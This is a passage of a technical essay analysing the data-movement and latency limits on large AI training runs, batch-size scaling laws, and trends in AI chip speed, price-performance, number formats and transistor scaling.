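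Large runs combine these methods because the number of GPUs is the product of all the splits, while the traffic is roughly their sum. The Falcon-180B run used 64 copies of the model, eight pipeline stages and an eight-way split of each layer, for a total of 4,096 GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that if network traffic were the only concern, a very large cluster that grew sixteenfold should double the number of copies, double the number of stages and split each layer four times as finely.

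### Why layers and steps stay serial

With all of these methods, a layer cannot start processing a token until the previous layer has finished with it. Pipelining keeps the GPUs busy with other tokens in the meantime. The backward pass also goes through the layers in sequence, but in reverse. Training steps are serial too, because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

Larger models need more training steps. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the best use of a fixed amount of training compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so a developer with a hundred times the compute should use ten times the parameters and ten times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the run takes ten times as many steps. For the run to finish in the same three months,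 each step must take a tenth of the time while involving ten times the arithmetic. That requires a hundred times as many GPUs, each doing a tenth as much arithmetic per step. As runs keep growing, each GPU's share of a step eventually becomes so small that moving data takes longer than computing with it.

### The latency wall

The absolute limit comes from adding up delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat each layer as a block of two matrix multiplications. With L blocks, a forward pass needs 2L multiplications in sequence, and the backward pass needs at least another 2L. If each multiplication takes at least t_L, however small the matrices, a training step takes at least 4L × t_L.

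They set t_L at 9 microseconds. On an A100, the GPU before the H100, they measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a multiplication with Nvidia's standard software, and network delays add a similar amount. With 100 blocks, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

A model with N parameters needs 20N tokens, which makes 20N/b steps with b tokens per batch. All of them must fit into the training time t_train, so

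N ≤ (b / L) × t_train / (80 × t_L).

Three months of training allows 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds each. With a batch of 4 million tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model with about 440 trillion parameters. Each token takes three multiply-accumulate operations (MAC) per parameter, so a model with N parameters takes 60N² MAC to train, or about 2×10^31 FLOP at this size. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten any of the delays within a step.

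A run at that limit would waste most of its hardware. To keep every pipeline stage busy, the developer needs about 2L microbatches, and each GPU must do six multiplications for each of them, two going forward and four going back. That makes 12L delays per step instead of 4L. The largest model is then a third as big and uses a ninth of the compute:

T = (1/960) × (b/L × t_train/t_L)² MAC

With the same inputs, T is about 3×10^30 FLOP. Because the formula squares the inputs, halving t_L quadruples the limit, and a threefold error in any input changes the result ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say the result is accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude. They think technology like today's could cut delays about tenfold at most, because that would bring the delay between chips to within a few times that of an ordinary memory access.

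Current runs are far from this limit. A single GPU in the Falcon-180B run spent about a millisecond on a typical multiplication, more than a hundred times the assumed delay.

Epoch AI estimated the limit separately in a study of how large training runs could become by 2030. It assumed batches of 60 million tokens, runs of up to nine months and delays that grow as more machines take part in each all-reduce. In its example of 300 million H100s, each multiplication takes 50 microseconds instead of 9. The study puts the limit between 3×10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. Its agreement with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the study took its figure for delays inside a GPU from their work. The agreement also depends partly on offsetting assumptions, since the study's much larger batches raise the limit and its longer delays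 lower it.

### The bandwidth limit

Bandwidth causes trouble well before latency does. A machine with arithmetic speed C handles a block of the weight matrix with d′ rows and columns, and b′ tokens at a time. For each microbatch it does 6 × d′² × b′ MAC and receives about 8 × d′ × b′ numbers from other machines. Arithmetic grows with the square of d′ and traffic only in proportion to it, so the block must be large enough for the arithmetic to take at least as long as the traffic. If the network delivers B numbers a second, the smallest such block has

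d′ = 4C / 3B.

Memory sets the smallest b′ in a similar way. The machine must read and rewrite a running gradient for every weight each time a microbatch arrives, so each microbatch needs enough tokens for the computation to take at least as long as that reading and writing.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph apply this to a standard machine with eight H100s, treating it as one large GPU because the InfiniBand links between machines are the tightest constraint. At 16-bit precision, d′ is 26,400 and b′ is 591. The machine takes about 104 microseconds to do a multiplication of that size. Replacing t_L with this time lowers the limit by a factor of about 130, to 2×10^28 FLOP.

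The full simulation also includes delays, caches and the best mix of the four methods. Its limit is the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The H100 again reaches about 2×10^28 FLOP for dense models, while the older A100 reaches 3×10^28. The slower A100 has the higher limit because Nvidia raised the H100's arithmetic speed by more than its memory and network bandwidth.

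They also simulated H100s with improved connections:

| Assumed hardware | Limit for efficient training of dense models |
|---|---|
| H100 with standard links | 2×10^28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1×10^29 FLOP |
| NVLink speed across the whole cluster | 4×10^29 FLOP |
| Both | 5×10^31 FLOP |

Each improvement is worth much less without the other, because as soon as engineers relax one constraint they run into the next.

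### The same calculation for a 72-GPU rack

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph did not model Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, so the right-hand column below is a rough calculation that reworks their formula for it. The calculation assumes, in round figures, that each GPU does 1.25×10^15 MAC per second at 16 bits, moves 8 terabytes per second to and from memory, and has a link out of the rack that carries 50 gigabytes per second in each direction. It counts the rack as one machine, as the group of eight H100s was.

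| | Eight H100s | 72 Blackwell GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4×10^15 MAC/s | 9×10^16 MAC/s |
| Numbers received from outside | 2×10^11 per second | 1.8×10^12 per second |
| Smallest efficient weight block, d′ | 26,400 | 66,700 |
| Smallest efficient number of tokens, b′ | 591 | 625 |
| Time for one such multiplication | 104 microseconds | 31 microseconds |
| Limit for a three-month run | 2×10^28 FLOP | 2×10^29 FLOP |

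The rack raises the limit about tenfold. Joining nine times as many GPUs would have raised it 81-fold, to about 1.5×10^30 FLOP, if each GPU were no faster than an H100. Most of that gain disappears because of the imbalance between arithmetic and data movement that worries Dettmers. Each Blackwell GPU computes about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, but its external link is no faster.

The result depends heavily on the external link's bandwidth. Doubling it would cut the time for the smallest efficient multiplication to under 8 microseconds, and latency would then limit training runs to around 3×10^30 FLOP. The calculation ignores delays and uneven traffic inside the rack, so the figure of 2×10^29 FLOP is no more reliable than the original estimate, and perhaps less.

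### How fast batches can grow

Each of these limits rises with the square of the batch size, so a developer who could use batches ten times as large could train with a hundred times the compute. The obstacle is the critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch saves few steps and mostly wastes data.

A batch gives a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. Doubling a small batch removes much of the noise, so the model reaches the same quality in about half the steps. Once the estimate is good, more data per step adds little. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, fitted this trade-off to training runs at the chip company Cerebras. With D_min for the fewest tokens that can reach a given quality, B for the batch size and B_crit for the critical batch size, the tokens needed are

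D = D_min × (1 + B/B_crit).

At the critical batch size, a run needs twice the minimum number of tokens and twice the minimum number of steps. At four times that size, it needs five times the minimum tokens, so it uses 2.5 times as much compute as at the critical size but takes only 38% fewer steps. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the batch at the critical size but still assume 20 tokens per parameter. This assumption is too optimistic by up to a factor of two in compute because it leaves out the extra tokens.

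Their assumption about how fast the critical batch size grows, however, looks too cautious. They reasoned that the better a model becomes, the more samples it takes to tell which change would improve it further. The critical batch size should then rise as the model's avoidable error falls, growing roughly as the sixth root of training compute, so a million times the compute would allow batches only ten times as large.

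The measured growth is faster. Just before the paper appeared, Zhang and colleagues found that the critical size grows as the number of training tokens to the power 0.47 and hardly depends on model size. Bergsma and colleagues found almost the same exponent with a different training method and a different definition of "critical".

Others have measured the optimal batch size, which gives the lowest error for a fixed amount of data. It is usually smaller than the critical size because it is chosen without considering the benefit of finishing sooner. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (Schaipp, 2026) fits a law that treats batch size and number of steps separately, and compares it with earlier laws, including one from DeepSeek. The last column below assumes compute-optimal training, where the number of tokens grows roughly as the square root of compute.

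| Source | Batch size | Growth with tokens D | Growth with compute T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (assumed) | Critical | D^0.33 | T^0.17 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Critical | D^0.47 | T^0.24 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Critical | D^0.46 to D^0.5 | T^0.23 to T^0.25 |
| Bergsma and colleagues | Optimal | D^0.38 | T^0.19 |
| Schaipp | Optimal | D^0.57 | T^0.28 |
| DeepSeek | Optimal | D^0.69 | T^0.33 |

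All the measured exponents are higher than the assumed one. For a run of 2×10^28 FLOP, the assumption gives a batch of about 27 million tokens, while Zhang and colleagues' law gives about 105 million. When Epoch AI put that law into the full simulation, the limit for efficient training on H100s rose from 2×10^28 to about 3×10^30 FLOP. With DeepSeek's law it rose to 3×10^33. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered the DeepSeek result too optimistic because many of DeepSeek's models had trained on more data than is compute-optimal. Bergsma and colleagues' finding supports their caution, because if batch size depends on data, a law fitted to compute will predict the wrong batch size whenever the ratio of data to parameters changes.

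Smaller results support the same conclusion. In a test with 10.4 billion tokens, *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found almost no difference in final error between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law predicts a critical batch size of about 900,000 tokens for that much data, so some training methods may tolerate larger batches than the law predicts. Schaipp notes earlier evidence that the Muon optimizer does. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical size also rises during a run, so a developer can start with small batches and enlarge them.

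All this evidence is weak because it comes from much smaller training runs. One of the larger runs that Bergsma and colleagues used to check their laws had 3.3 billion parameters and 30 tokens per parameter, which is about 2×10^21 FLOP. Applying the result at 2×10^28 FLOP means extrapolating across seven orders of magnitude, and such fits can go wrong. Schaipp's law predicts optimal batch sizes well, but for one dataset it implies that a large enough model could predict text with no error, which is impossible. The sixth root is probably too pessimistic, but nobody knows by how much. The original limit of 2×10^28 FLOP is therefore better read as the low end of a range that extends to at least 10^30.

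### Depth, data and duration

The limits fall with the square of the number of layers, so it matters how much deeper larger models need to be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph took their rule from the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, in which the number of layers grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.27. They assumed that batches grow slightly faster than this, so b/L changes little and they could treat it as fixed. But Hoffmann and colleagues chose those depths without testing whether wider, shallower models would have done as well. Epoch AI mentions experiments in which researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of performance. If developers could train models with half as many layers from the start, the limits would quadruple. Whether they could is still a guess, because a model may need some layers to learn even if it works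 without them after training.

Many developers also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. At fixed compute, ten times as many tokens per parameter means about 3.2 times the data and a model 3.2 times smaller. If the batch stays the same, the number of steps also rises 3.2-fold. If the batch instead grows as the square root of the data, as the newer measurements suggest, the number of steps rises only 1.8-fold. The smaller model also has fewer layers, which shortens each step, so the total serial delay grows by about 30%.

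Bergsma and colleagues go further and find that a smaller model with extra data can be the best choice for a developer who wants to finish training quickly. Their result depends on a model twice as large taking twice as long per step. If developers could instead spread each model over enough GPUs to make all steps equally fast, a large model with too little data would be the quickest choice. Equal step times are the more realistic assumption near the latency wall.

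The limit also grows with the square of training time. Training for six months instead of three would quadruple the limit for eight-GPU H100 machines, to about 8×10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI says runs rarely last longer than six months, because the hardware and methods become outdated before the model is finished.

Developers also face pressure to keep training runs short. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, reports that most of the couple of dozen production runs he had data on took hours or days. He used to support large training clusters at Microsoft and now works for VAST, a data storage company. In his account, developers prefer short runs because round-the-clock supervision is exhausting and a failed short run wastes days instead of months. He gives the example of a month-long run on 10,000 GPUs, which 100,000 GPUs could finish in three days.

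His example comes to about 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. Under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the limit for a three-day run on eight-GPU H100 machines is a nine-hundredth of the three-month limit, or about 2×10^25 FLOP. His tenfold speed-up would barely fit within that limit, and a further tenfold speed-up would exceed it. A company that insists on finishing in days could therefore reach the data-movement limit years before one that can wait three months.

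### Sparse models, several sites and reinforcement learning

Most of the calculations above describe dense models, but many leading models now use a mixture of experts. With E experts per layer and one active for each token, the limit is proportional to b²/E, so sparsity raises it only if the batch size b grows faster than the square root of E. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows as the square root and obtained a limit of 7×10^28 FLOP on H100s, a little higher than for dense models. They called this assumption uncertain, and it remains so because Bergsma and colleagues and Schaipp derived their later batch-size laws from dense models. Assuming one expert per token is also optimistic, since models that use several must combine their outputs, which adds traffic like that of tensor parallelism.

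Training across several sites deals mainly with a different problem. According to Lockwood, Microsoft designed its Fairwater data centres, which each draw about 450 megawatts, to support training across distant regions. A developer would put complete copies of the model at each site, so that only gradients have to travel between them. A run of 2×10^28 FLOP has about 13 trillion parameters and, with the batch size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, takes a step roughly every 0.8 seconds. Light crosses 1,000 kilometres of fibre in about 5 milliseconds, which adds little to each step. Bandwidth matters much more, because with two sites, each must receive 26 terabytes per step at 16 bits, or over 30 terabytes per second.

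A developer could let each site take, for example, 100 steps on its own before combining the results, which would cut this traffic a hundredfold. But the sites' copies of the model would diverge between combinations, so this is a different training algorithm, and it may learn less from each token. If it worked well enough, it would also weaken the latency wall, because Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's limit assumes that each step starts only after the previous one finishes. Without such a change, extra sites provide more electricity and more room for GPUs, but they don't reduce the number of layers each token goes through or the number of steps the run needs.

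Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Each attempt can run within one scale-up domain. The attempts are text, which uses very little bandwidth, and the machines that generate them need only an occasional new copy of the weights. A developer could therefore use far more GPUs for this stage than for ordinary training.

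It does have its own serial limit, because a language model writes one token after another. If an attempt takes 30,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, it lasts five minutes, so only about 26,000 successive rounds of attempts fit in three months. Developers can start new attempts before the latest update has arrived, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself.

Lockwood suspects that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model, which relied on reinforcement learning, on a smaller and older cluster than the one it used for its largest model of early 2025. He infers this from release dates and Microsoft's announcements, so the evidence about the hardware is weak. If he is right, developers have already found a way to improve models that depends less on the size of a single tightly connected cluster.

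### Do the paper's dates still hold?

In November 2024, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected the largest training runs to reach the efficiency limit in about three years (late 2027) and the latency wall in about seven (late 2031). They assumed that the compute used in the largest run would keep growing 4.2-fold a year.

The largest run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 used about 5×10^26 FLOP. At the same growth rate, the largest run in October 2026 would use a little over 2×10^27 FLOP, about a tenth of the efficiency limit for H100s. The largest run would pass that limit, 2×10^28 FLOP, in the spring of 2028, a few months later than the paper predicted. It would reach the rough limit for 72-GPU racks, 2×10^29 FLOP, in late 2029 and the latency wall in early 2033.

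The growth forecast has therefore held up fairly well, but the three-year date is now mostly irrelevant because no developer is likely to attempt a record run on machines with eight H100s by 2028. The corresponding date for 72-GPU racks is about two years later, or later still if batches can grow as fast as Zhang and colleagues found.

Shortages of electricity and chips would probably limit training runs before data movement does. In its study of 2030, Epoch AI estimated that supplies of both would allow a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. The 72-GPU rack starts to lose efficiency at about that size, even with the paper's cautious assumption about batches.

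The seven-year date depends even more on money than on hardware. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at the H100 rental prices of September 2024. A run at the latency wall would use twenty times as much compute, so no developer could afford to test whether the wall exists unless chips became much cheaper.

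## What the measured hardware trends show

Performance per chip and performance per dollar show no slowdown in growth so far. Both are well above their 2018 levels, and performance per dollar improved unusually fast in 2025. But much of the recent gain came from using lower-precision arithmetic and putting two dies (pieces of silicon) in each package. At 16-bit precision, each die in Nvidia's Blackwell chips is only about 10 to 25% faster than the H100 of 2022.

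### Speed, price and energy

The 16-bit speed of AI chips has risen 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, according to Epoch AI. These are peak speeds, because Epoch AI's database of over 180 accelerators is based on manufacturers' datasheets.

To measure price-performance, Epoch AI adds up the speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter and divides the total by what buyers spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, a dollar bought 49% more performance each year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%. The calculation covers 24 chip models and multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so running twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits doesn't count as an improvement.

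The interval reflects only the scatter of twelve quarters around a trend line, not errors in the prices, most of which are estimates. The twelve quarters also include only one complete change of generation, from Hopper to Blackwell. Price-performance rose by just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* estimates that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown 32% a year. Because it covers a longer period, this rate is steadier and a better basis for a forecast than the 49% figure, which depends heavily on one successful generation.

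Of the three measures, energy efficiency shows the most sign of slowing, though the evidence on it is less clear. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. The more recent overview repeats the 40% figure but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is only 29% a year. The lower rate fits better with the overview's estimate that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. That works out at 28% a year from the A100's release in 2020 to the first Blackwell sales in late 2024.

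### Chip generations at a fixed precision

The table compares Nvidia's main data-centre chips since 2017. The speeds come from Epoch AI, with two exceptions. The B200's 4-bit speed comes from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the planned speed of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, comes from *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The 32-bit column shows the speeds of ordinary arithmetic units, and the last two columns show the speeds of tensor cores.

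| Chip | Pieces of silicon for arithmetic | 32-bit FLOP/s | 16-bit FLOP/s | FLOP/s in the shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 1 | 1.6×10^13 | 1.2×10^14 | 1.2×10^14 (16 bits) |
| A100 (2020) | 1 | 2.0×10^13 | 3.1×10^14 | 3.1×10^14 (16 bits) |
| H100 (2022) | 1 | 6.7×10^13 | 9.9×10^14 | 2.0×10^15 (8 bits) |
| B200 (2024) | 2 | 6.2×10^13 | 2.2×10^15 | 9.0×10^15 (4 bits) |
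| Rubin (planned) | 2 | – | – | 5.0×10^16 (4 bits) |

From the V100 to the B200, over the seven and a half years to late 2024, speed rose about fourfold at 32 bits (20% a year), 18-fold at 16 bits (48% a year) and 75-fold in the shortest format (79% a year). The lowest rate matches an older estimate from Epoch AI for raw operations per second, before tensor cores and shorter formats. All three rates are correct, so the annual rate of improvement varies fourfold with the choice of precision.

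At 16-bit precision, the speedup from one generation to the next has not shrunk steadily. The A100 was about 2.6 times as fast as the V100, the H100 3.2 times as fast as the A100, and the B200 2.2 times as fast as the H100. The last gain works out to 71% a year if the period ends when Nvidia announced the B200 in March 2024, but 45% a year if it ends with the first Blackwell sales.

The B200's speedup over the H100 comes mostly from using twice as much silicon. Each of its two dies (single pieces of silicon) does 1.1×10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, only 11% more than the H100's single die. In the GB200, the slightly faster version for Nvidia's 72-GPU rack, the gain per die is 26%.

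Measuring progress at a fixed precision can also mislead, because designers stop improving formats that customers no longer need. The B200 is slower than the H100 at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, but this matters little to AI developers. If they all moved to 8 or 4 bits, a lack of growth in 16-bit performance would matter just as little.

Rubin's planned 4-bit speed is 5.6 times the B200's. Patel and colleagues expected it to draw about 1,800 watts, compared with roughly 1,000 for a B200, so its speed per watt would rise about threefold. They trace the gain to several sources:

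- a newer manufacturing node;
- separate dies for input and output, which might free 20 to 30% of the main dies' area;
- larger arithmetic units;
- possibly higher clock speeds, which the extra power would allow.

Rubin's 16-bit speed is probably less than a quarter of its 4-bit speed. The B300, an improved Blackwell chip from 2025, already does arithmetic five to six times as fast at 4 bits as at 16.

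### Performance per dollar since 2018

The next table gives billions of FLOP/s per 2025 dollar. It combines Epoch AI's estimates of price and relative performance with the speeds at each precision. The GB300 is the version of the B300 made for Nvidia's rack.

| Chip and date of purchase | At 16 bits | In the shortest floating-point format |
|---|---|---|
| A100, early 2023 | 24 | 24 |
| H100, early 2023 | 30 | 61 |
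| H100, late 2025 | 38 | 76 |
| GB200, late 2025 | 67 | 270 |
| GB300, late 2025 | 59 | 355 |

From the A100 to the GB300, operations per dollar increased by a factor of 15 in the shortest number format but only 2.5 at 16 bits. The GB300 provides fewer 16-bit operations per dollar than the GB200 because it costs about 13% more and is no faster at that precision.

This affects the headline trend too. Epoch AI's method adjusts for how many bits each number uses, but the GB300's 4-bit speed is high even after that adjustment. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of 40% a year, somewhat less than the fitted 49%. Using the GB300's 16-bit speed instead, and leaving the other chips unchanged, lowers the 40% to 31%, close to the long-run rate.

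Dettmers's claim that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018 is wrong for data-centre chips, even if 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic are ignored. Nvidia's leading data-centre chip at the time was the V100, which would have had to cost no more than about $1,800 in 2025 dollars to match the GB200's 16-bit speed per dollar. The V100's predecessor, the P100, launched at $5,700.

Gaming cards come closer to supporting him. Nvidia launched the RTX 2080 Ti in September 2018 at about $1,000, and Epoch AI lists its 16-bit speed as 1.1×10^14 FLOP/s. That works out to 110 billion FLOP/s per dollar, compared with 67 billion for the GB200. Gaming cards kept improving, and the RTX 4090 of 2022 offered about 200 billion per dollar at its launch price of $1,600. But a researcher who once trained models on gaming cards and now needs data-centre GPUs gets less arithmetic per dollar than in 2018. The extra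 money buys fast links and more memory, with 180 gigabytes on a B200 compared with 11 on an RTX 2080 Ti.

Comparisons over longer periods can also obscure differences in precision. According to Epoch AI's overview, the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100. But with both chips at 16 bits, the H100 is 52 times as fast for six times the price, or about nine times as much computation per dollar. The figure of 17 requires running the H100 at a lower precision than the P100.

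### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference on processors, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally attributed a thousandfold gain in AI hardware performance between 2012 and 2022 to four causes. He credited number formats with a factor of 16, specialised instructions with 12.5, manufacturing with 2.5 and sparsity with 2.

Published chip speeds confirm the total. Nvidia's K20X of 2012 reached 3.9×10^12 FLOP/s at 32 bits. The H100 reaches 2×10^15 at 8 bits, and Nvidia's figure for sparse models is 4×10^15, about a thousand times the K20X's speed. Without sparsity, the gain is about 500-fold at 8 bits, about 250-fold at 16 bits, and only 17-fold at 32 bits.

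Sparsity here means setting two of every four neighbouring weights to zero so that the chip can skip them. Patel and colleagues say that nobody uses this feature. If they are right, developers got only half of Dally's thousandfold gain in practice.

The speeds also suggest a different breakdown from Dally's. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic became 17 times as fast, and switching from it to 16-bit tensor cores on the H100 multiplies the speed by about 15. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a speedup of about 10 times for the same switch in a study of 47 accelerators. Going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed, and sparsity provides the final doubling.

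The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit multiplier takes about a sixteenth of the space of a 32-bit one, which matches Dally's factor of 16 for number formats. His factor of 2.5 for manufacturing is too small to explain the 17-fold rise at 32 bits, so larger chips, higher power and better design must have supplied the rest. On a logarithmic scale, where such factors add up, his figures attribute 13% of the overall gain to manufacturing. That share would be 41% if manufacturing had produced the whole 17-fold rise.

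Specialised instructions gave such a large gain because they spread the energy used to fetch and decode an instruction over many multiplications. If this overhead uses 30 times as much energy as one multiplication, an instruction that does a single multiplication uses 31 units of energy. With 64 multiplications per instruction, each uses about 1.5 units, a 21-fold saving. With 1,000, each uses 1.03 units, which saves only another 30%. Nvidia continues to enlarge its arithmetic units, which Patel and colleagues believe grew from 32 by 32 in Hopper to 64 by 64 in Blackwell. Larger units still help by reusing data more, but most of the possible saving on instruction overhead has already been made.

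Designers can also free up chip area by cutting functions that AI doesn't need. For the B300, Nvidia removed many of the units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations use, and put 4-bit and 6-bit units in their place. That raised 4-bit speed by over 50%, but Nvidia can't repeat the gain by removing the same units again.

### How far precision can still fall

A B200 does arithmetic four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. Developers who train at 16 bits could therefore compute up to four times as fast on existing chips by switching to 4 bits, and those who train at 8 bits up to twice as fast. Such switches usually take years. In *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025), Epoch AI expected 8-bit training to become standard only around 2028, with 4-bit training perhaps following later if developers can keep it stable.

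Nvidia's 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor to cover a wider range, so storage averages 4.5 bits per number. If the scale is 1 and training raises a weight from 2 to 2.01, rounding turns it back into 2. Developers therefore keep a more precise copy of the weights to accumulate small updates, and use 4-bit numbers only as inputs to the large matrix multiplications.

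The best evidence that 4-bit training works comes from Nvidia itself. In 2025 its researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly with 4-bit multiplications, and reported accuracy comparable to an 8-bit version's. They kept the most sensitive layers at higher precision. The run took about 7×10^23 FLOP, several hundred times less than the largest known runs, so it doesn't show that 4-bit training stays stable at the frontier.

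Using 4 bits is easier for inference, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 4-bit experts show. The returns from going below 4 bits look poor. In Dettmers's experiments with stored weights, 4 bits generally gave the best accuracy for a given amount of memory, and 3 bits did worse. Dettmers stopped working on quantization in August 2024, partly because he thought the research was reaching diminishing returns.

Microsoft researchers have gone further and trained a 2-billion-parameter model whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1, with accuracy close to that of ordinary models its size. But the numbers those weights multiply still had 8 bits, and Nvidia's tensor cores have no mode for three-valued weights, so on today's GPUs the method mainly saves memory and data movement.

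If moving training from 8 bits to 4 doubled its speed, the gain would equal about two and a half years of the long-run trend in performance per dollar. Halving twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, would add another five years if each step also doubled the speed, but there is no good evidence yet that training would work at those precisions.

### Distortions in published specifications

Nvidia's headline 16-bit speed for the H100 is 1.98×10^15 FLOP/s, which assumes sparsity. Comparing it with the A100's speed without sparsity makes the H100 look 6.3 times as fast as the A100 instead of 3.2.

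Nvidia also adds both directions together when it quotes bandwidth. Blackwell's NVLink carries 900 gigabytes per second each way, which Nvidia reports as 1.8 terabytes per second. Networking companies usually quote one direction, so comparing the headline figures makes NVLink's advantage over an ordinary network look twice as large as it is.

A system's GPU count can change while its hardware stays the same. In March 2025 Nvidia planned to count dies instead of packages from Rubin onwards, so a rack with 72 packages would have been called "NVL144". Nvidia later went back to calling the rack NVL72. Dividing the rack's speed by 144 instead of 72 gives half the speed per GPU.

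Peak speed measures only matrix multiplication. In the attention layers of a language model, an H100 also calculates exponentials, and with 8-bit numbers these take as long as the matrix multiplications. If the two ran one after the other, doubling the speed of the tensor cores, which do the multiplications, would make the layer only a third faster. Programmers run the two at the same time as much as they can, and Nvidia made the exponential units 2.5 times as fast in the B300.

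Prices are also hard to compare because they include the seller's margin. In Epoch AI's figures, Google's TPU v6e has two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300, but the TPU is valued at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the GB300 at what customers pay Nvidia. If a seller's gross margin is 70%, the same chip has 3.3 times the performance per dollar at cost that it has at its selling price. This difference doesn't explain the upward trend, because Nvidia's main chips alone improved by about 46% a year between the first and last quarters.

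The price may also leave out part of the system. Epoch AI's recent series counts only the accelerator, while an older one used an eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server. Based on accelerator prices alone, a GB200 gives 1.76 times as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100, which reduces its advantage in speed per dollar to slightly under 1.6 times.

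### Telling a lasting slowdown from a pause

Quarterly averages are a poor guide to hardware progress. Epoch AI's series barely improved in the year and a half before mid-2024, which might have suggested that progress was over, but its fastest improvement came just afterward. It is sounder to compare each generation with the previous one at the same stage of its life, such as when volume sales begin.

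At the long-run rate, performance per dollar should rise about 1.7-fold over a two-year generation and threefold over two generations. A GB200 in late 2024 gave more than twice as much 16-bit speed per dollar as an H100 in early 2023. The H100 gave only 27% more than the A100s buyers could still get at the time, so one weak generation is not unusual. Two weak generations in a row, at a precision developers actually use, would be much stronger evidence of a lasting slowdown. Epoch AI's price-performance series ends in 2025, before Rubin, so it can't yet show whether that has happened.

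If selling prices per FLOP/s stop falling, production costs would help to identify the cause. If the production cost per FLOP/s is still falling, the likely cause is a shortage or a lack of competition, either of which can be temporary. If it has stopped falling too, the problem lies in the technology. Speed per watt and per square millimetre of silicon would show whether designers are improving the chip or just adding more silicon.

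Results on real tasks matter too, because peak speed can leave out improvements elsewhere in the system. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The estimate for agents also accounts for memory and communication between chips. On those figures, each unit of peak speed supported nearly 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, so users could keep seeing gains for some time after a chip's arithmetic stopped improving.

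## How much smaller transistors still deliver

Nvidia made the H100 and its Blackwell chips on closely related versions of one TSMC process, so the small gain per die between them is poor evidence about newer transistors. TSMC's plans for its next full generation, A14, are better evidence. A14 should reach volume production in 2028, about three years after N2, with roughly 1.2 times N2's density and 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. Transistors are still improving, but at that pace their density grows by about 6% a year, whereas it once doubled every two years.

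### What stops transistors shrinking

As a transistor's channel gets shorter, the drain's electric field reaches further along it and lowers the barrier that keeps electrons in the source, so more current leaks when the transistor is off. Designers can reduce this leakage by thinning the channel or putting the gate on more of its sides.

Electrons can also cross a barrier they lack the energy to climb over. This quantum effect, called tunnelling, becomes exponentially more likely as the barrier gets thinner. It first became a problem for manufacturers in the insulator under the gate. In the late 2000s they switched to materials that give the gate the same control at a greater thickness, but that solution doesn't work for tunnelling from source to drain. Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate that silicon gates can't work reliably below 4 to 5 nanometres, and expected the industry to reach that length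 by 2030. Gates in leading processes are still roughly 12 to 16 nanometres long, so that date looks too early. Tunnelling is unavoidable, but the gate length at which it becomes intolerable depends on the material.

Leakage below the threshold voltage, the same problem that ended Dennard scaling, limits how far operating voltage can fall. At room temperature, the current falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the gate, so reducing it by a factor of 100,000 takes at least 300 millivolts. The transistor needs more voltage on top of that to switch on strongly, plus a margin for variation between transistors. Leading chips therefore still run at around 0.7 volts. Switching energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so halving the voltage would cut that energy by three-quarters.

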